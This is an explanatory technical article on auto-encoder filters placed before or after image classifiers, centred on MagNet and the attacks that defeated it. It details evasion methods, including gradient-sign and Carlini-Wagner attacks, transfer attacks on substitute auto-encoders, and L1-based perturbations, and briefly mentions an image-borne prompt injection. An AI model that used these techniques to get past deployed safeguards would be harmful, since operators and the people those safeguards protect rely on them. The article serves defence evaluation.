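# Auto-encoders as input and output filters for machine learning models

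## What the two filters are and which attacks they are meant to stop

An auto-encoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. Engineers use auto-encoders to shrink data, clean up noisy pictures and spot unusual records. Security researchers have also tried using them to protect another machine learning model that is already in service. An upstream filter processes a user's input before it reaches the protected model, to try to remove changes an attacker has made. Some versions reject suspicious inputs outright. A downstream filter processes the model's answers before the user sees them, so that they reveal less about the model and the data behind it.

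Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Take one that reads handwritten digits. Its input x is a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 brightness values. Its output is a list of ten numbers, one for each digit. In general, for k classes,

f(x) = (p₁, …, pₖ), with every pᵢ ≥ 0 and p₁ + … + pₖ = 1.

The classifier's output f(x) consists of confidence scores, which are the probabilities it assigns to the possible classes. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The network first computes a raw score zᵢ for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities by the rule pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Once the classifier is in service, an ordinary user can only send an input x and read f(x). A filter can go on either the input or the output.

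### How an auto-encoder works

An auto-encoder consists of an encoder E and a decoder D. The encoder turns an input x of d numbers into a code of m numbers, where m is usually much smaller than d. The layer that holds the code is called the bottleneck. The decoder turns the code back into d numbers, so the whole network is A(x) = D(E(x)).

Training needs no labels. Given examples x₁, …, xₙ, the training procedure adjusts the parameters of both halves to make the average squared distance between each example and its rebuilt version as small as possible:

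L(A) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − A(xᵢ)‖².

The reconstruction error of an input x is the distance ‖x − A(x)‖. For a picture, ‖x − A(x)‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all the pixels. Without a bottleneck, the network could bring the loss to zero by copying its input, which would make it useless as a filter. If it has only 30 numbers to describe 784 pixels, for example, it cannot copy everything, so minimising the loss favours encoding patterns that recur across the training set, such as strokes and loops. Natural digits occupy a tiny region of the space of all 784-pixel pictures, most of which look like static. Researchers call this region the data manifold. The case for an upstream filter assumes that A's output is close to the manifold even when its input is not.

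In the simplest case, E and D are both linear and the data are centred on zero. The best A is then exactly a projection P onto the m directions in which the data vary most. If an attacker adds a change δ to the picture x, then A(x + δ) = Px + Pδ, so the filter removes the part of δ outside those m directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Real auto-encoders are not linear, but what they can and cannot represent is still a good first guide to what they will remove.

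A denoising auto-encoder learns from damaged copies. The training procedure adds noise η to each example and scores the network on how well it recovers the clean original:

L(A) = average of ‖x − A(x + η)‖².

Copying the input no longer minimizes the loss, because a copy keeps the noise, so this variant can work even with a wide middle layer. However, its output can be blurry. When several clean pictures could have produced the same damaged copy, squared error is lowest if the network returns their average, and averages of pictures are blurry. The noise in training is also usually random, while an attacker chooses δ carefully, so a low loss on random noise does not guarantee that the network will remove the attacker's δ.

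### Before the model and after it

As formulas, the two arrangements are

f(A(x)) for a filter before the model, and B(f(x)) for a filter after it.

A is trained on the kind of input the classifier receives, which is 784 pixels in the example, and B is trained on lists of confidence scores, which have ten entries in the example. An operator could install both and serve B(f(A(x))). In every case, f is unchanged. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024), from the European telecommunications standards body, calls defences of this type model-agnostic. Much of their appeal is that an operator who cannot retrain a deployed model can still add a filter before or after it. Its references include MagNet, a 2017 system that puts auto-encoders before an image classifier, and Purifier, a 2020 system that puts one after a classifier to reshape its confidence scores.

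### Evasion and oracle attacks

*Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), a guide from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists threats across a model's life cycle. Two of them, evasion and oracle attacks, work through the model's inputs and outputs, which these filters control.

In an evasion attack, the attacker searches for a small change to an input that causes a large change in the output. ENISA compares this to an optical illusion for the algorithm and gives the example of images projected onto a house that make an autonomous car brake. The attacker starts with an input x that the classifier f labels correctly and looks for a change δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that makes the top class of f(x + δ) wrong. The limit ε usually keeps the change too small for a person to notice. The altered input x + δ is called an adversarial example.

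One of the oldest recipes shows how little work this can take. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of an online guide to AI security from a non-profit best known for its work on web security, gives the formula for the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, l)).

Here J measures the classifier's error on the correct label l, and θ stands for its parameters. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the error. The attacker changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the error. If a score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the attack would shift it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the small shifts from 784 pixels add up.

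Some attackers instead concentrate the change in one spot, for example with a sticker on a road sign. How concentrated the change is matters for filters. In discussing the related problem of poisoned training data, OWASP notes that slight image compression can neutralise high-frequency noise, but a visible patch needs stronger treatment.

In an oracle attack, the attacker sends the classifier a series of chosen inputs and studies its answers. The inputs don't have to fool the classifier, because the attacker wants information, mainly of three kinds.

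In model extraction, the attacker makes a working copy of a model f by collecting pairs (xᵢ, f(xᵢ)) and training a new model g to reproduce them, or in some cases by solving for the parameters of f directly. ETSI (2021), an earlier edition of the mitigation report, distinguishes this from stealing the parameters through the computer's memory or through side channels (physical traces such as timing or power use). Filtering the model's answers cannot prevent that kind of theft.

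A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained its model only on cancer patients, learning that someone's record was in the data reveals that they were diagnosed with cancer. In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses "member" whenever the model's highest confidence score exceeds a threshold τ, because classifiers tend to give higher scores on examples they were trained on.

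Model inversion works backwards from a model's output to an input. ETSI defines it as finding an input for which the model gives a specified prediction. With a face recogniser, an attacker might adjust a picture step by step until the score for one named person is close to 1, and the picture may then resemble that person. An attacker who has obtained the confidence scores for somebody else's input can also train a separate network to reconstruct that input.

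The two families of attacks overlap. As ENISA notes, an oracle attack can prepare for an evasion attack, so a downstream filter that hides confidence scores may slow down an attacker who ultimately wants to fool the classifier.

### What the attacker knows

Any measurement of a filter depends on how much the attacker knows about it. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the filter. A grey-box attacker knows its design, such as the number of layers and the training method, but not its trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows everything about it. OWASP uses a similar scale of zero, partial and perfect knowledge, but applies it to the protected model f, which an attacker may know better or worse than the filter. For example, an attacker may have a full copy of f because its developer published it, but not know that an auto-encoder filters its inputs. Stopping this attacker is a much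 easier test of the filter than the phrase "white-box attack on the classifier" suggests.

Attackers can work without knowing the model's internals. OWASP describes attackers who estimate the gradient by comparing the model's scores for two nearly identical inputs. Others use only the predicted class, and these attacks are called label-only when the aim is to learn about the model or its data. An attacker can also build adversarial examples on a substitute model that performs a similar task and send them to the real one, relying on the two models making similar mistakes.

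An adaptive attack targets the model f and its filter A together. For an upstream filter, the attacker chooses δ to make the error of f(A(x + δ)) large, whereas an attacker unaware of the filter would use f(x + δ). This is barely harder for a white-box attacker than attacking f alone, because an auto-encoder is an ordinary neural network and the attacker can backpropagate through A much as through a few extra layers of f. Experiments that test A only on adversarial examples made against f alone therefore provide little evidence about an informed attacker.

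ETSI said in 2021 that most defences against evasion address specific attacks and break easily once the attacker adapts. It added that a breakable defence may still be enough for some uses, since adaptive attacks take more effort and are therefore less likely in practice. This reasoning seems sound for a low-value target, but it weakens once somebody publishes the attack as reusable code.

### The proposal and the guidance around it

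*Securing AI*, a March 2024 article by the consulting firm Wavestone, lists auto-encoders, generative adversarial networks and federated learning as three methods that stand out for their effectiveness against several attacks at once. It describes the auto-encoder's effect as if the prompt "were summarized and rewritten to remove undesirable elements". An auto-encoder placed upstream of the model transforms the input and removes potential malicious payloads, which makes evasion harder. One placed downstream reduces the model's "verbosity", the amount of information in its output, to protect against oracle attacks.

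The article reports no test of either filter. It also applies the same idea to very different kinds of data. One of its examples of evasion is a white image containing an instruction in white text, aimed at a model that describes pictures. OWASP classes such cases as prompt injection and distinguishes them from evasion, because the attacker supplies instructions rather than misleading data. It is not obvious that an auto-encoder that smooths away pixel noise would also remove a sentence that a language model will follow.

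The two measures themselves are mainstream advice, with or without an auto-encoder. Wavestone says that it wrote the practical guide for ENISA, which recommends both and lists "input denoising" among the ways to carry out the first. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that its American publisher still updates, has an entry for each. Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), a white paper from a French AI association, reproduces the wording of those entries. The names vary more than the substance does:

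| Guidance | Measure on the input | Measure on the output |
|---|---|---|
| ENISA, 2021 | Apply modifications on inputs | Reduce the information given by the model |
| ETSI, 2024 | Input restoration | Output obfuscation; obfuscated confidence scores |
| ATLAS, as given by Hub France IA, 2026 | Input Restoration | Passive AI Output Obfuscation |
| OWASP | Input distortion | Obscure confidence |

ATLAS defines input restoration as preprocessing all the data that reaches the model to "nullify or reverse potential adversarial perturbations". Output obfuscation lowers the fidelity of what the user receives, which can make it harder for an attacker to extract information or refine an attack. NIST (2025), the American standards institute's report on attacks against machine learning, is more general. It classifies attacks, including evasion and privacy breaches, describes ways to manage their consequences,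 and is meant to give other standards a common vocabulary.

The guides hedge this advice heavily. OWASP warns that attackers can work around distorted inputs, and that hiding confidence scores does not fully prevent label-only membership inference. It also compares hiding scores to gradient masking, which makes the gradient hard to compute without making the model any less sensitive to small changes. OWASP calls gradient masking fragile when used alone. ENISA gives the simplest advice on outputs, which is to report the predicted class without its probability. It then largely undercuts this advice by warning that, in many cases, research has shown that "minimal information is sufficient to mount ...". ENISA also acknowledges that its guide's controls for machine learning lack in-depth validation and that nobody has standardised how to implement them.

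### What a filter does to information

Information theory sets a limit that applies to both filters. Let S be something the attacker wants to learn, such as whether a certain patient's record was in the training data, and let Y = f(x) be the confidence scores. The mutual information I(S; Y) measures, in bits, how much a sight of Y reduces the uncertainty about S. If the filter B works from Y alone, then

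I(S; B(Y)) ≤ I(S; Y).

This is the data-processing inequality. Processing an answer can preserve or lose information about S, but it cannot add any. The same holds for the input filter. If C is the true class of the picture, then I(C; A(x)) ≤ I(C; x), so the filtered picture contains no more information about C than the original.

The condition "from Y alone" is not met if engineers train a downstream filter on the same private records as the classifier. Those records are a second source of information, so the filter's output could in principle reveal something that f(x) did not.

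A filter placed before the classifier can raise accuracy, even though the inequality means it can only lose information, because the classifier makes poor use of the information in an adversarial example. A person still sees a 7 in the altered picture, so the evidence for a 7 is still there, but the classifier errs because it also responds to δ. Removing δ helps as long as the evidence for the 7 survives.

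ENISA notes that modifications should not overly affect performance on benign inputs. Meeting this condition is the first practical difficulty, because an auto-encoder has no record of which details are malicious. It discards whatever it cannot represent in its code, which may include a faint stroke that separates one digit from another, or an unusual but genuine feature in a medical scan.

To limit the damage from distorting inputs, OWASP suggests running the model on both the original and the distorted input. The operator keeps the answer to the original when the two answers roughly agree and uses the answer to the distorted version when they differ strongly. This requires at least one extra run of the model per request, and an adaptive attacker can look for a perturbation δ that makes both answers wrong in the same way. On the output side, confidence scores can be useful to the people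 receiving them. A doctor, for example, may need to know whether a model is 55% or 99% sure. When such uses rule out removing the scores, OWASP advises rounding them or adding noise.

The other difficulty is that limiting the information in each answer does not limit the total across many answers. If the filter is as strict as possible and reveals only the predicted digit, each answer can carry at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Membership in the training set is only one bit, so this limit does not rule out membership inference from a single answer. For larger secrets, the attacker can send more queries, and n answers can carry up to about 3.3n bits, or some 33,000 bits for 10,000 queries. These are upper bounds, and real answers overlap a great deal and reveal far less about any one secret.

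An attacker can also recover some of the information the filter removed. The attacker starts with two pictures that the classifier places in different classes, queries the picture halfway between them, keeps the half of the interval in which the class changes, and repeats. Twenty queries are enough to locate a point where the prediction changes, with an error of about a millionth of the distance between the two pictures. The distance from an input to that point can then substitute for the missing confidence score, because the classifier tends to be unsure about inputs near a boundary. ENISA acknowledges in a footnote that more queries can sometimes bypass a restriction on outputs, and ETSI lists a cap on queries alongside obfuscation as a defence against both model theft and the extraction of training data. OWASP calculates that with a cap of one query a minute, an attack that needs 10,000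 queries takes about seven days, or less if the attacker can spread the work over several accounts.

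## MagNet: rejecting or repairing images before classification

MagNet filters images before they reach the classifier and can either reject or repair them. Meng and Chen (2017) designed it around two explanations of why classifiers mislabel adversarial examples. Some altered images lie far from the data manifold, where the classifier had no training examples but must still assign a class. Others lie close to the manifold, but the classifier generalises badly there. MagNet therefore uses detectors to reject distant images and a reformer to replace nearby ones with reconstructions that should lie on or closer to the manifold. The name refers to a magnet, which attracts nearby iron particles but cannot move distant ones.

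Both parts use auto-encoders trained only on ordinary images. Some earlier detectors were trained on adversarial examples, and Meng and Chen objected that such a detector recognises the attack used to create its training data but generalises poorly to others. MagNet needs no examples of any attack and reads only the final layer of the classifier f.

### One image, step by step

Suppose a user submits a picture x of a handwritten 7. The reconstruction detector uses an auto-encoder A trained on clean digits and measures the reconstruction error

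E(x) = ‖x − A(x)‖ₚ.

With p = 1, E(x) is the sum of absolute differences over all pixels, and with p = 2 it is the Euclidean distance. A larger p gives more weight to the pixels that the auto-encoder reconstructs worst. The detector rejects x if E(x) exceeds a threshold τ.

The operator sets τ using clean images held out from training. A lower threshold catches smaller attacks but rejects more honest users' images, so Meng and Chen chose a tolerable false-positive rate and set τ as low as that rate allowed. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they tolerated 0.1%, so at most five of their 5,000 held-out images could exceed τ. With so few images determining the threshold, the true false-positive rate could easily be half or double the intended one. The calculation also uses no adversarial examples, so exceeding τ shows only that an image is unusual, which is indirect evidence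 of tampering.

Some attacks change the pixels so little that E(x) looks normal. For these, MagNet has a divergence detector, which compares the classifier's answer to the submitted picture, f(x), with its answer to the rebuilt one, f(A(x)). For a clean 7 the two lists of confidence scores should nearly agree. For an adversarial example, rebuilding may remove enough of the attacker's change to shift the scores noticeably, even if the pixels hardly move. The detector measures the disagreement between two lists P and Q by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

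JSD(P‖Q) = ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ), with M = ½(P + Q).

The divergence is zero when the lists are identical and reaches log 2, about 0.69, when they put all their probability on different classes.

Meng and Chen ran into a numerical problem here. Classifiers often give their top class a probability so close to 1 that large changes in the logits barely register. They therefore divided the logits by a temperature T greater than 1 before converting them:

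pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

In a two-class example, the logits might be 30 and 10 for x, and 16 and 12 for A(x). The leading class's margin shrinks from 20 to 4, but at T = 1 its probability only falls from 1.00 to 0.98, and the divergence is 0.006. At T = 10 the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.60 and the divergence is 0.054, almost nine times as large. For this detector too, the operator sets the threshold using clean images.

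If any detector rejects x, the process stops. Otherwise the reformer passes A(x) to the classifier, and the user receives f(A(x)). Meng and Chen also considered a reformer that only adds random noise, but the noise would disturb altered and unaltered images alike.

The auto-encoders in the experiments were tiny, with only three filters (small pattern-matchers that slide across the picture) in most layers. They compressed their input little or not at all. The MNIST reformer reduced 784 pixels to 588 numbers, and one of the MNIST detectors had a middle layer three times wider than its input. For colour photographs, the middle layer was as wide as the input, and Meng and Chen trained the network as a denoising auto-encoder instead of relying on a bottleneck. MagNet is therefore weak evidence about auto-encoders that compress heavily.

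### Results when the attacker does not know about MagNet

Meng and Chen tested MagNet on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Their classifiers correctly labelled 99.4% of clean MNIST images and 90.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The attacker had a full copy of the classifier but did not know about the filter.

The attacks included the fast gradient sign method and an iterative version that takes many smaller steps. DeepFool, another of the attacks, repeatedly estimates where the nearest boundary between classes lies and moves towards it. The strongest was an attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had published shortly before. In its basic form it looks for the change δ that minimises

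‖δ‖₂ + c · g(x + δ), with g(x′) = max(zₗ(x′) − maxᵢ≠ₗ zᵢ(x′), −κ).

Here l is the correct class, and c sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. The term g falls as some wrong class overtakes l and stops falling once that class leads by κ. Researchers call κ the "confidence" of the attack, although it is a gap between logits, not a probability. A higher κ produces a larger change that is more likely to fool other models too.

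The table gives the share of adversarial examples that each system either rejected or labeled correctly. Where Meng and Chen ran an attack at two strengths, the table gives the result for the larger change. L∞ limits the largest change to any pixel, L2 the Euclidean size of the whole change, and L0 the number of pixels changed.

| Attack | MNIST, no filter | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
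|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 91.1% | 100.0% | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| Iterative, L∞ | 72.0% | 100.0% | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| Iterative, L2 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L∞ | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |

The perfect scores on MNIST mean little because the fast gradient sign attack changed each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the undefended classifier still got 91% of those images right. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) treat 0.3 as the standard limit for MNIST in *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of attacks on such defences. The Carlini and Wagner rows are more informative because that attack fooled the undefended classifier every time.

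Meng and Chen also varied κ, which showed how the reformer and detectors work together. At low κ, the altered image stayed near the manifold and the reformer could repair it. At high κ, the reformer failed, but the change was large enough for the detectors to flag. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dipped at intermediate κ, where the reformer was already less effective and the detectors did not yet detect the changes reliably, but it stayed above 80% at every setting they tried.

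MagNet's detectors did poorly in a recent evaluation. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, used MagNet as a baseline on CIFAR-10 and measured how often it correctly told clean images from altered ones. Its accuracy was 81% against projected gradient descent, a standard iterative attack, but about 57% against Carlini and Wagner's attack and 44% against Square, which uses random search. For rotated or blurred images it was about 49%, no better than chance. Kaul and colleagues were promoting a rival detector and had little reason to tune MagNet, and their score doesn't account for altered images that the reformer would have repaired. Even so, the results cast doubt on the hope that a detector trained only on clean images would generalise to any attack.

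### Choosing an auto-encoder at random

In a white-box test, Meng and Chen ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on the reformer and classifier together, and accuracy fell to zero. They were not surprised, arguing that adversarial examples must exist as long as the combined system falls short of human judgement, and that a defender can only make them hard to find.

They took their idea for hiding them from cryptography. A good cipher can be public because its security rests on a secret key, so they proposed training many auto-encoders and picking one at random when an image arrives. A grey-box attacker would not know which one was in use. To make the auto-encoders A₁, …, Aₙ differ, they trained them together with the loss

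L(x) = Σᵢ MSE(x, Aᵢ(x)) − α Σᵢ MSE(Aᵢ(x), Ā(x)),

where MSE is the mean squared error and Ā(x) is the average of the n rebuilt images. The first sum penalises bad reconstructions, and the subtracted one rewards auto-encoders for straying from the average.

A little algebra shows how mild this pressure is. Let eᵢ = Aᵢ(x) − x be the error of one auto-encoder and ē the average error. Apart from a constant factor, the loss equals

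(1 − α) Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − ē‖² + n‖ē‖².

Meng and Chen set α to 0.2, so errors peculiar to one auto-encoder are penalized at 80% of the usual rate, while shared errors receive the full penalty. The loss is still lowest when every auto-encoder rebuilds x perfectly, in which case their outputs are identical. It also encourages differences only in the rebuilt images, and does not directly address whether a single change can fool the classifier behind all the auto-encoders, which is what an attacker needs.

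The experiment used eight auto-encoders on CIFAR-10. Meng and Chen removed the detectors because Carlini and Wagner's attack, as published, could handle only one network. They kept κ at zero because MagNet relied on the detectors to stop stronger examples. They then built adversarial examples against one auto-encoder at a time. Accuracy was 0% or 0.1% when the defender used that same auto-encoder, above 90% when the defender used any of the other seven, and between 80% and 82% when the defender chose randomly among all eight.

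The rise from 0 to about 80% comes almost entirely from the attacker guessing the wrong auto-encoder. Seven times out of eight, the defender uses a different auto-encoder from the one the attacker targeted, and 7/8 of roughly 92.5% is 81%. More auto-encoders would have raised the figure towards 92%, but only against an attacker who still targeted just one of them.

An attacker may also get past random choice by retrying. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that if a randomised classifier gets an input right with probability p on each independent try, it gets it right N times in a row with probability p^N. An image that fools only one of MagNet's eight auto-encoders has a 1/8 chance of success on each try. After ten tries with a fresh choice each time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰,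 or 74%. In their slides, *A Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Chen suggest one random pick per session, which helps only if the attacker cannot easily start a new session.

### Carlini and Wagner train their own copies

The grey-box defence assumed that adversarial examples made for one auto-encoder would rarely work on another. But adversarial examples built on a substitute model often fool the real one, which researchers call transfer. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the share that transfers ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data.

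Attackers can raise that share. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that examples transferred easily when any wrong label would do, but that examples made with existing attacks to produce a particular wrong label almost never produced that label on another model. When they built each example to fool several models at once, a large proportion of the targeted examples transferred with their intended labels. The examples also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service whose model the researchers could not inspect.

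Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, applied the same idea to MagNet. They knew the classifier and the design of the filter, as the grey-box setting allows. The defender had 16 auto-encoders, whose parameters the attack never used. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 of their own to play the detectors and reformers, and looked for an image x′ that would fool all the copies together:

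minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(Rⱼ(x′)) − zₜ(Rⱼ(x′)), −κ) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0).

The first term keeps x′ close to the original. The second is a sum over the attacker's reformers Rⱼ, and it falls as the classifier favors the target class t after each reformer is applied. The last term adds a penalty whenever a detector's reading Dⱼ exceeds its threshold τⱼ. This one extra sum overcomes the obstacle that had led Meng and Chen to leave out the detectors. The attack finds the constants c and d by binary search.

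To leave room for error, Carlini and Wagner set κ to 1, so the target class had to win by a small margin. They also made their own detectors reject 1% of clean images, compared with 0.1% for the real ones, so that an image that passed these stricter copies would probably pass the real detectors too. They then ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent. The attack did not query the defended system, so a limit on queries would not have stopped it.

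The attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. These were targeted attacks, with the wrong label drawn at random, which is harder than causing any mistake. Averaged over 1,000 test images, the required L2 change rose from 1.64 without a filter to 2.25 with MagNet on MNIST (about 37%), and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10 (about 50%). Spread evenly over the image, the CIFAR-10 change would be about two brightness levels out of 255 per colour value, instead of about one and a half. MagNet therefore required larger changes, but a person would struggle to see the difference.

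Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the CIFAR-10 version from its description because Meng and Chen had not released code for it. For the MNIST version, they used Meng and Chen's code but trained new parameters. Retraining seems fair, since the defence was designed so that its parameters could vary from one training run to the next.

### Getting through without knowing the filter is there

Carlini and Wagner's attack still required knowing that the defence used auto-encoders. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that requirement. They attacked the bare classifier and submitted the results to the protected one, as in Meng and Chen's black-box tests, but they measured the size of a change differently. Their attack minimises

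c · g(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖₂² + β‖x′ − x‖₁.

The added L1 term is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, multiplied by a weight β. After each step, the algorithm restores any pixel that changed by β or less to its original value and shrinks the other changes by β. With β at 0.1, for example, it removes every change smaller than a tenth of the brightness range. The attack therefore concentrates on the pixels that matter most to the classifier.

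On MNIST about 90% of these examples got past MagNet, compared with 10% for the pure L2 attack at its best setting. On CIFAR-10 the figures were about 80% and 52%. A plausible reason, at least for digits, is that a few bold marks look more like pen strokes than the faint, scattered noise that the reformer smooths away. Meng and Chen's own lowest MNIST score, 92%, may reflect the same weakness, since it came against the L0 attack, which changes as few pixels as possible.

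The CIFAR-10 result is less certain than the MNIST one. Lu and colleagues could not reproduce a MagNet as effective as the published version, and their version let through many more ordinary L2 examples than Meng and Chen had reported. Attacking without knowledge of the filter also required larger changes to the images. On MNIST, the most successful L1-based examples had an average L2 change of about 2.8, compared with 2.25 for Carlini and Wagner's harder, targeted attack.

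Lu and colleagues then tried to strengthen the filter, using suggestions from Meng. Adding two divergence detectors on MNIST cut the L1-based attack's best success rate from 90% to 56%, but accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.1% to 97.8%. Widening the auto-encoders from 3 to 256 filters improved the defence against the L2 attack but weakened it against the L1-based attack, whose success rate rose to 94% on MNIST and from 80% to 94% on CIFAR-10. A more capable auto-encoder reproduces its input more faithfully, possibly including the attacker's changes.

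### Why secret parameters did not work like a key

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* when a defender may fairly keep something secret. Following Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in security, they assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. They accept a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. MagNet's random choice meets both conditions reasonably well, because the defender can train new auto-encoders and a new choice for each image leaves little to extract.

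An attacker could usually defeat MagNet with the wrong key, meaning auto-encoders other than the defender's. With a good cipher, a key that differs from the right one in a single bit is useless, so an attacker with 32 wrong keys has learned nothing about the right one. By contrast, MagNet's auto-encoders all learned nearly the same task from similar images and fed the same classifier, which the attacker knew completely, so their differences hardly affected the attack. An image that fooled 32 auto-encoders from the same training recipe usually fooled the next one as well, so Carlini and Wagner never had to discover the defender's parameters.

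Meng and Chen wrote that a cipher is safe "as long as there is no better attack" than trying every key. Transfer was a better attack on MagNet, so the number of keys hardly mattered. Choosing among 16 auto-encoders amounts to a four-bit key, which is far too short by cryptographic standards, but even a million auto-encoders would not have helped much if they shared the same weaknesses.

Keeping a model's parameters secret can still help defend it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) measured how much secrecy helped Magika, a neural network that Gmail uses to identify file types and send attachments to the right malware scanner. Magika is not an auto-encoder, but the same question applies to both. An attacker who had Magika's exact parameters and could change ten bytes of a file fooled it about 90% of the time. When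 the defender retrained the network and kept the new parameters private, an attacker with one substitute model succeeded 35% of the time. Training more substitutes brought the success rate back towards the original level. Nasr and colleagues then added their own defence, which Gmail adopted. With it in place, even a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. They aimed to stop Magika from being the weakest part of the system, which is easier than making it unbreakable.

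By that standard too, MagNet looks weak, because attacking it has become cheap. Carlini and Wagner published their attack code in 2017. In the *AutoAdvExBench* tests, five of six language-model agents broke a re-implementation of MagNet when they had its source code, cutting its accuracy from 71.1% to between 0.1% and 0.4%. The agents cost between about $0.50 and $4 per defence. Carlini and colleagues warn that their versions of the defences may be simplified, so an attack that breaks one may not break the original. The agents may also have seen the published attack in their training data, though real attackers can read it too.

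### The arithmetic of false alarms

A filter also has to deal with honest users, who usually far outnumber attackers. Suppose a service receives a million honest requests and its detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Meng and Chen's setting for each MNIST detector. It rejects 1,000 honest images. If 100 attacks arrive in the same period and the detector catches 99 of them, it raises 1,099 alarms, of which 9% are real. With only ten attacks, the share is about 1%. In general, for a attacks, n honest requests, a detection rate d and a false-positive rate φ,

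share of alarms that are real = a·d / (a·d + n·φ).

If there are 100 attacks per million honest requests, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for half the alarms to be real. Lowering the rate that far lets more attacks through. A rate that low is also hard to check, because a set of 5,000 clean images would produce only 0.5 false alarms on average.

Using several detectors raises the false-alarm rate, because MagNet rejects an image if any one of them flags it. The two MNIST detectors together could reject up to 0.2% of legitimate images. On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen allowed 0.5% for the reconstruction detector and 1% for each of two divergence detectors. If all three use their full allowance, they would raise between 10,000 and 25,000 false alarms per million legitimate requests, depending on how much the images they flag overlap. Even if MagNet caught all 100 attacks, no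 more than about 1% of its alarms would then be real. These rates assume that live images resemble the clean ones used to set the thresholds. A new camera or poor lighting could raise them.

The reformer rejects no images, but it can cause the classifier to mislabel clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the full MagNet system lowered accuracy on clean images from 90.6% to 86.8%, or 38,000 more failures per million images. The detectors were allowed to reject at most 25,000 clean images per million, so at least 13,000 of these failures would be images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the reformer rebuilt them. The grey-box experiment, which used eight reformers and no detectors, suggests a similar loss. Choosing among the reformers at random gave 89.0% accuracy on clean images, or 16,000 fewer correct answers per million.

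Whether a service can tolerate false alarms depends on what happens after a rejection. A face-recognition gate can prompt a rejected visitor to look at the camera again, so a false alarm is only a minor nuisance, but the retry also gives an attacker another chance. If a service sends every alarm to a human reviewer, then in the example with 100 attacks and a 0.1% false-positive rate, the reviewer would have to check about ten legitimate images for every real attack detected.

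## Why some adversarial inputs pass through an auto-encoder

Meng and Chen designed MagNet assuming that an attack moves a picture off the data manifold and that an auto-encoder can move it back. An example with three input numbers shows how well this protects a model when the assumption holds, and which attacks still work.

### A filter in three dimensions

Suppose every natural input lies in the plane x₃ = 0, so x₁ and x₂ vary but x₃ never does. The classifier answers "positive" or "negative" according to the sign of

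s(x) = x₁ + 4x₃.

The filter is A(x) = (x₁, x₂, 0). It rebuilds every natural input perfectly, so it costs nothing on clean data.

The input x = (1, 0, 0) has a score of 1. An attacker who adds (0, 0, −0.3) lowers the score to 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and fools the unfiltered classifier. The filter resets x₃ to zero, which restores the score to 1. But if the attacker adds (−1.1, 0, 0) instead, the score is −0.1 with or without the filter, because the altered point still lies in the plane.

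Without the filter, the shortest path to the boundary is in the direction opposite to the classifier's weight vector (1, 0, 4) and has length 1/√(1² + 4²) = 1/√17, or about 0.24. With the filter, the score is x₁ and the shortest distance is 1. The filter therefore makes the smallest successful change about four times larger, but an attack is still possible.

Training does not correct the weight of 4 on x₃, because 4x₃ is zero on every training example. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that something similar happens in small neural networks. If the training data lie in a flat subspace, training never changes the part of the first-layer weights at right angles to it, so that part keeps its random starting values. Under certain conditions, those weights allow a small change to the input, at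 right angles to the subspace, to flip the network's answer.

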